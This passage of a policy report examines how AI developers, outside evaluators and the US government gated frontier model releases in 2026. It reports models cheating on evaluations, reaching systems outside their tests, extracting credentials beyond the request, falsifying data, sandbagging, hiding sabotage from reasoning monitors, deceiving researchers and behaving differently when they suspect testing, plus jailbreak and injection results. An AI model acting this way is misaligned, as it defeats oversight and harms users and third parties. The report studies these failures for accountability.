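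In September, after the change, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence on tasks against unauthorised behaviour. So a developer with a conflict of interest can still stop a release. But when it does release a model, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was good or the pressure to release was strong.

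### What outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators could help answer that question, but the company decides whether to invite them. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises outside testing of capabilities if it thinks a launch warrants deeper study and such testing is "available and feasible". In the framework it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input.

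METR, a non-profit evaluator, has published more about its terms than most evaluators. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Not being paid for assessments spares METR the usual problem of an auditor paid by its client, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models.

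Outside evaluators get little time before a launch. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, and used five tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also had ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. It based that assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of earlier models, with its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

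METR drafted a summary for each model, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that external testing was consistent with the company's finding on automated research. But METR had described its work as "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Although these statements are compatible, a customer could easily mistake the evaluators' involvement for certification, because Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, near the top.

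METR has had deeper access when it has examined a whole company instead of one launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. In the autumn, Anthropic gave it extensive private data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where redactions had affected the evidence.

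Those terms left METR free to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had published a review of the corresponding section of the February Risk Report, originally finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Each review came out about three months after the report it examined, too late to affect the decisions the report described.

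The right to publish varies between engagements. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new approach to independent evaluators. Within seven weeks, however, METR published work on Anthropic under a right to edit, a right to veto, and a right to redact that METR could disclose.

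In 2025, Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive or scheme, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. Anthropic published that advice in the system card and released a later version of the model. Apollo had no power to block either kind of deployment.

Advice about internal deployment is useful only if it arrives before staff start using the model, and in 2025 it often did not. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked companies when their outside safety tests took place. The answers from Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI included one that outside tests finished only after broad internal deployment, and another that outside evaluations of scheming, cyberattack and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being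 tested) came before it. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, described an alignment evaluation that blocks internal use, but OpenAI runs that test itself.

### One engagement in detail: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the model with its coding tools. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

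METR wanted to estimate Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated too often for the estimate to mean much. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

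| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well have been the best judgement available, but much of the evidence for this outside opinion came from the model's own developer.

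METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported incidents, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments, among other practices. It warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to hide it. A traditional evaluation before release could not determine whether they had, METR said, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

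Events soon supported the warning. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, the day after METR's post, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR had based its reassurance on the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and shared, which did not cover everything that was happening.

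METR understood informally that OpenAI would review its work only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still considered the exercise an excellent step forward and saw value in trying such arrangements before they became formal.

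### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Three months later, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. In the two-page document, these companies, the largest developers, promised to make outside checks routine. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and sets out its four points.

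Under the first point, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Under the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

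The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now there is no enforcement. Duball reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

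Even if every company keeps its word, the four points do not give anyone new power to stop a release. The auditor examines whether the company's controls work, not whether a particular model should be released, and the company does not have to wait for the findings before it launches. The board committee has to see that problems are fixed, but the points do not state that it can hold a model back in the meantime. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has that power. The commitment could be a real change for a company whose board has played little part in safety, since directors who have received an auditor's warning cannot later claim they were unaware of the problem.

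### From evaluators to auditors

Several proposals would make these occasional engagements more like a profession. METR has a detailed plan for its evaluators to work inside the companies. They would analyse a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. They would also assess whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm undetected, and estimate how much automation is speeding up capability growth. The purpose is to give the public better evidence, so METR would still be informing a decision that someone else makes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments.

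Ten days may be too few for outsiders to assess a new model, but METR's longer engagements suggest that they can reach informative and sometimes unwelcome conclusions when a company gives them enough access. Trump has questioned whether outsiders can do this work, telling reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. An auditor who sees everything will learn things that could help a rival, and a company has a legitimate reason to keep them out of print. Anthropic's redactions left readers with METR's conclusions but without most of the best evidence for them, so readers have to trust the auditor much as they previously had to trust the company.

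An auditor also needs rules to audit against. An accountant checks a company's books against rules that the company did not write. AI has few comparable rules, and under the Joint Commitment the companies that face the audits will help to write them. The measurements are also immature. METR's figures for Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and two competent auditors could have counted it differently. This supports METR's preference for experimenting before the arrangements become formal. But while the experiments last, evaluators work on terms that the companies can change.

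Funding will become a problem if auditing grows. METR can refuse payment because it carries out a limited number of assessments. Auditors covering every major release would need regular income, and if developers paid them, each developer could favour the auditor who caused it the least trouble. A levy on all developers, with someone else assigning the auditors, would reduce that risk. But it would require a body with the authority to collect the money, which a voluntary agreement does not provide.

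## What happened when models reached the gates in 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with its strongest hacking functions restricted. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was close to release, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws on its own.

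### August: acting before the answer was clear

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached Critical, the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds. Expert opinions and a few days of internal evaluations had not settled the question, but OpenAI announced the possibility the next day without waiting for a firmer answer. It paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including work during training and evaluation. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyberattack risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

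On 18 August, it emerged that OpenAI had for two weeks stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them into better isolated environments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

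OpenAI also described its new monitoring, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing being monitored (the computing used to run a model), though this varies a lot between jobs.

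It is hard to tell how much of this the Critical threshold caused. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to halt at that level, but it later wrote that it had paused the training to harden its infrastructure after a security incident in July. The threshold was probably the main reason for the extra controls on Astra, which OpenAI tied directly to the possible Critical rating, but a smaller factor in the two-week pause.

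### Testing needs its own gate

In July, models under test at OpenAI reached outside systems. Axios reported that Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found evidence that its models had also breached real-world systems. At both companies, the harm occurred during testing, which is meant to take place before a model is able to cause harm.

The conditions that make a capability test informative also make it dangerous. Testers give hard hacking problems to a well-equipped version of the model that rarely refuses, before anyone has decided that the model is safe to use. OpenAI later tested its safeguards and concluded that the ones already on its public products would have prevented the July incident, but it had not applied them to the tests.

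Before this kind of test starts, someone should have to confirm that the model cannot reach anything outside the exercise, that a monitor is running, and that a named person can stop the work. OpenAI has since adopted much of this, and it requires monitoring for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers, some of whom may struggle to afford them.

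A company tests a model to find out what it can do, but it needs to know roughly what the model can do before it can decide how tightly to contain the test. The best available answer is to contain each new model according to a pessimistic forecast based on its predecessor. This will sometimes waste money on a harmless model. It can also delay safety research, which is presumably why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

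### From Critical rating to release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and while taking the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

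In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, 27 days after first announcing its doubts. At launch, Astra would refuse advanced tasks such as writing a program to prove that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders within weeks, and a small group of testers got the advanced functions first.

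OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a paused task and continue it, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

### The evidence on refusals and scope

OpenAI had to address two risks, that people would misuse Astra and that Astra would act outside its instructions. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other AI models write the prompts for fixed tests of this kind, designing them to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. Sol's score is therefore low partly because of how OpenAI chose the prompts. Astra failed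 to refuse about one request in twelve, but these tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public version.

The security firm Gray Swan tested whether AI agents would obey hostile instructions hidden in material they read. Using 1,810 attacks, it estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra with safeguards and 27 per cent of the time against Sol.

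OpenAI's main evidence on unauthorised behaviour came from several new or expanded tests. The first three rows of the table below show results at the highest reasoning setting, without the outer safeguards.

| Situation | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has blocked a command | Retrying something similar or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
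| The model meets a warning or access restriction at work | Looking for another way to do the forbidden thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has an easier target nearby | A substantial attack on the target outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions | Any misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Replayed coding work from inside OpenAI | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 73 flags in 54,218 tasks | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks |

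The hacking exercise is the closest of these to a test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope when it is failing at its task. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym and hid a second copy of the answer in a neighbouring system outside the assignment. Getting that copy required real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. Astra left the neighbouring system alone and solved the assigned problem 1.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI had not trained it on planted targets like these, although it had penalised cheating in general.

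OpenAI gives Sol's failure rate as 56 per cent in its post of 1 September and 48 per cent in its launch announcement, though it describes the two tests in much the same way. Astra's rate is zero in both, so the discrepancy doesn't change which model did better.

OpenAI replayed old coding tasks from its staff, keeping each conversation unchanged up to the last turn. Astra and Sol each completed that turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, when the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Such cases were rare for both models, and Astra had about half as many as Sol, though it searched for credentials more often.

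### Why the good results are hard to interpret

Some of Astra's good behaviour may be due to a suspicion that it was being tested. In the replayed tasks, its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

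Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Clearer rules reduced the attacks, but OpenAI's result of zero on its own planted target did not hold in this somewhat different situation.

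The British result has the opposite problem from OpenAI's. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and if it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the system card.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. At the highest reasoning setting, though, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

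Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. It was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside harmless-looking text, and expected monitors to catch most highly destructive acts from the actions alone.

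OpenAI decided that Astra's better alignment results justified release despite the loss of monitorability. But the company also reads the model's reasoning to judge whether those results are genuine, so the results become less certain if the reasoning becomes less informative. This makes the case for release weaker than it appears. The tests give good reason to think that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol, but a comparison with Sol cannot show whether Astra does so reliably enough.

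OpenAI kept revising the published evidence after the launch. On 9 September, it expanded its account of the limitations and added that seeing no failures in these tests did not establish reliability elsewhere. On 22 September, it corrected health scores that were wrong because of a faulty configuration. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. OpenAI deserves credit for listing its changes, but anyone who relied on the first version to decide whether to use Astra had a less cautious account of the alignment evidence.

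### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6.2 Astra passed

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. During internal testing, however, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

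The criterion this time was alignment, and OpenAI gave up a flagship launch less than a month after the previous one. This is the clearest sign in these cases that an internal gate can stop a model as well as delay it. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published the test results behind the decision. System cards accompany releases, so the public gets far less evidence about a model that fails, perhaps a sentence instead of pages, even though the failure would reveal much more about where the pass mark is.

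OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by the blogger who writes as thezvi, summarises OpenAI's main findings. On most alignment tests, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

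The protections around GPT-6.2 Astra changed more clearly. OpenAI found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted the threshold at which the model refuses high-risk requests. It described the safeguards as its strongest yet. The stricter cyber protections could hinder some legitimate vulnerability research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI released after rating it High for AI self-improvement, so it also needed more protection in that area than its predecessor.

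The two models seem to have fared differently because GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the alignment of a model already in use and GPT-6.1 Astra did not. This is an inference, since no scores are available for GPT-6.1 Astra. If it is right, OpenAI's working pass mark is something like "no worse than the last release". That mark is practical because it gives staff a real comparison and prevents a sharp decline. But it relies on the last release having been good enough, and it becomes easier to meet as models get better at spotting tests. Mowshowitz argues that when tests become more misleading and the stakes rise, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. He is probably right that they are, but nobody has measured how much.

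### Mythos Preview and the choice of who gets access

Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview rather than which functions they could use. According to Claw Times, it withheld the model from the public because the model could find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave access to more than 40 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, along with $100 million in computing credits. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

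A release to a few dozen known partners is easier to control and gives them time to repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Everyone else has to wait, though, including small teams that maintain widely used software and may need the help most. OpenAI's approach gave ordinary customers Astra's other abilities straight away, but it depends on refusals, classifiers and monitors preventing misuse by a very large number of people.

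OpenAI was also acting on a written threshold. Even the July version of Anthropic's policy had no threshold specifically for cyberattacks, so the Mythos decision appears to have rested on the company's discretion. That discretion allowed Anthropic to act on a danger its formal thresholds did not single out, but it leaves outsiders with no rule to cite if Anthropic releases a similar model more widely next time.

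When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had recently found breaches in its own evaluations, so it needed to support that claim with public evidence. The guardrails may have been absent from those tests, as OpenAI's were, or Anthropic may have strengthened them afterwards.

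### What a different gatekeeper might have done

The gates affected when these models were released and who could use them, but in every case the developer set the criterion and judged the result. For GPT-6 Astra, a gatekeeper outside OpenAI could reasonably have decided differently on the same evidence. The British institute had not resolved whether the model would attack outside targets in real use. Waiting for its follow-up experiments would have delayed the release somewhat longer, but might have shown whether the 60 attacks were harmless play-acting or a serious warning.

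OpenAI had reasonable grounds not to wait. Astra did better than Sol on nearly every alignment test, its most dangerous functions were restricted, and monitors covered its tool use. An outside gatekeeper might have accepted these reasons and released the model on the same day. But it would have had no launch of its own to protect, and OpenAI would have had to persuade it that the remaining question could wait until after release.

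## How does the United States government review models before release?

The federal government is the closest thing American developers have to an outside gatekeeper. A developer can let officials examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to chosen partners. The review is voluntary, and no published rule lets officials refuse a release. In June 2026, however, the government made Anthropic suspend two models and asked OpenAI to postpone a public launch, which OpenAI did.

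### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a test and a procedure. The main agencies were the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the Defense Department; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

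A classified benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that definition, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

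The review framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in that category.

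Trump declined to sign an earlier draft with a 90-day review, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to David Sacks, an influential adviser who had left the White House. Sacks also kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory.

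Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law. Developers also cannot sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### What a model can pass or fail

The order contains no test that a model can fail. If the NSA finds that Tern's hacking ability is above the classified threshold, Tern becomes a covered frontier model, but it faces no second test like OpenAI's review of safeguards. The only consequence is that the government may see Tern early, if the developer agrees. If the developer plans to give Tern to its dozen security firms on 1 March, officials could have it from 30 January, but the developer can go ahead on 1 March whatever they have found. If Tern is below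 the threshold, the finding has no consequences.

No review result requires anyone to withhold Tern, so the review is a release gate only if officials can persuade the developer to wait or can use some other power.

The 30 days also end earlier than many people assumed. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis from June, points out that they run only until the model's release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access can last, so a developer and the government could agree to restrict Tern to those partners indefinitely.

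The criterion covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that deceived its own users, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security threats such as cyberattack. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment, which a test of hacking ability alone could miss.

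### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over it with executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies only the benchmarking process, but an unnamed official argued that details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

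That remark appears in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing from a non-profit suing for the text. The filing also summarises what anonymous sources told Axios about the contents. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could pose a national security risk, apparently without clearly defining either criterion. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access. Officials from several parts of the administration examine it, and the company's own employees have restricted access.

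If this last detail is accurate, the framework goes well beyond the order. Developers fix flaws in the weeks before a launch and use new models to work on their own code, so a month of restricted access would make the review a gate on internal deployment too. However, the account is third-hand, and "restricted" could mean anything from a ban to a requirement that users sign in.

Models with published weights are exempt, although Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told the industry they might include them. The exemption is hard to defend on grounds of safety. The government can have a closed model switched off within hours, as happened to Anthropic, but nobody can recall published weights, so early review is most useful for the models the framework exempts. But Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models,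 would have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme.

Protect Democracy sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on 1 September. Two weeks later it had received 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly everything of substance blacked out, except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers.

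The administration does not appear to have released the text since then, and its newer announcements concern other arrangements. On 9 October, after one of Anthropic's test models had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the White House's AI task force told developers that they must report and fix security incidents. According to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties. On 3 December, the companies behind the Joint Commitment agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

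### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Before the order, the government was testing models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after public release. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for informing the public about the testing.

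CAISI published reports on some models, but in June officials told it to pause the reports while the agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, through NIST, consults on the design of the benchmark and the framework, while the NSA's director decides which models are covered. CAISI can still test models under its agreements, but nothing made public gives it authority to stop a release. Moving the central decision to the NSA helps because the agency's staff know a great deal about breaking into computers and can work with classified material. The move also has a drawback, because CAISI's reports were the part of federal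 testing that outsiders could check.

### What officials did in the summer of 2026

Officials began influencing releases before the order existed. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to add another 70 organisations to the about 50 already in its restricted preview of Claude Mythos. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a deeplearning.ai article, the White House opposed this, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

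On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, nobody had used this export control authority to govern access to a model before. Mythos 5 came back first, for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and the office lifted all controls on 30 June.

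OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

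According to the *Telegraph*, the government also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed that decision in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites the *Telegraph* report. The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the *Telegraph* is the only source for this account.

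A lasting ban could have cut off useful test results. The British institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra had revealed misbehaviour that OpenAI's own test missed. With CAISI's reports on hold, the British results were also among the few government findings about new American models available to the public. Two days after the *Telegraph*'s report, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the open questions about the framework.

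### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the centre-left think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that government review amounts to licensing. It argues that no single step is a licensing regime, but that together the steps form one because officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. It describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later as voluntary in name only.

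The administration says it works with companies and does not regulate them. In the order, Trump presents the policy as an alternative to "overly burdensome regulation", and the clause on licensing formally expresses that view. In July, a White House official told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the recent dealings between government and companies were "delivering results". Both June restrictions were also short, lasting nineteen days for Anthropic's models and two weeks for GPT-5.6, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

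The table compares a typical licensing regime with the text of the order and with what happened in June and July.

| | Typical licensing regime | Executive Order 14409 | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does release need permission? | Yes | No | OpenAI waited for approval before the broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Can developers read the standard? | Usually | No, the benchmark is classified | No published standard |
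| Is there a time limit? | Often | Up to 30 days for the government's access, none for the partners' | No published limit |
| What if a developer goes ahead anyway? | A penalty | Nothing | Unknown, but export controls took two Anthropic models off the market |
| Can a developer appeal? | Usually | No enforceable rights | No published route |

The GPT-5.6 case fits the description well. OpenAI had a model ready, officials asked it to wait, and it launched the model broadly only after they approved. The Anthropic case was closer to a product recall, because Fable 5 was already in public use. The link between the two cases is a reasonable inference from their timing, since a company that has just seen a rival lose its best models at 90 minutes' notice has good reason to treat the next request as an instruction.

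Still, these cases involve two companies in a single month, and both began before the framework was finished. They show that officials can hold back a major developer's model, but are much weaker evidence that officials now do so routinely. Protect Democracy told the court on 1 September that new models were already going through the review, but outcomes are not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have delayed any of them. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the power the government showed in June, but whether it applies to the system run since August is unproven.

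The phrase also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Unlike a typical licence applicant, an AI developer doesn't know what to submit and can't challenge a refusal.

### What the critics want changed

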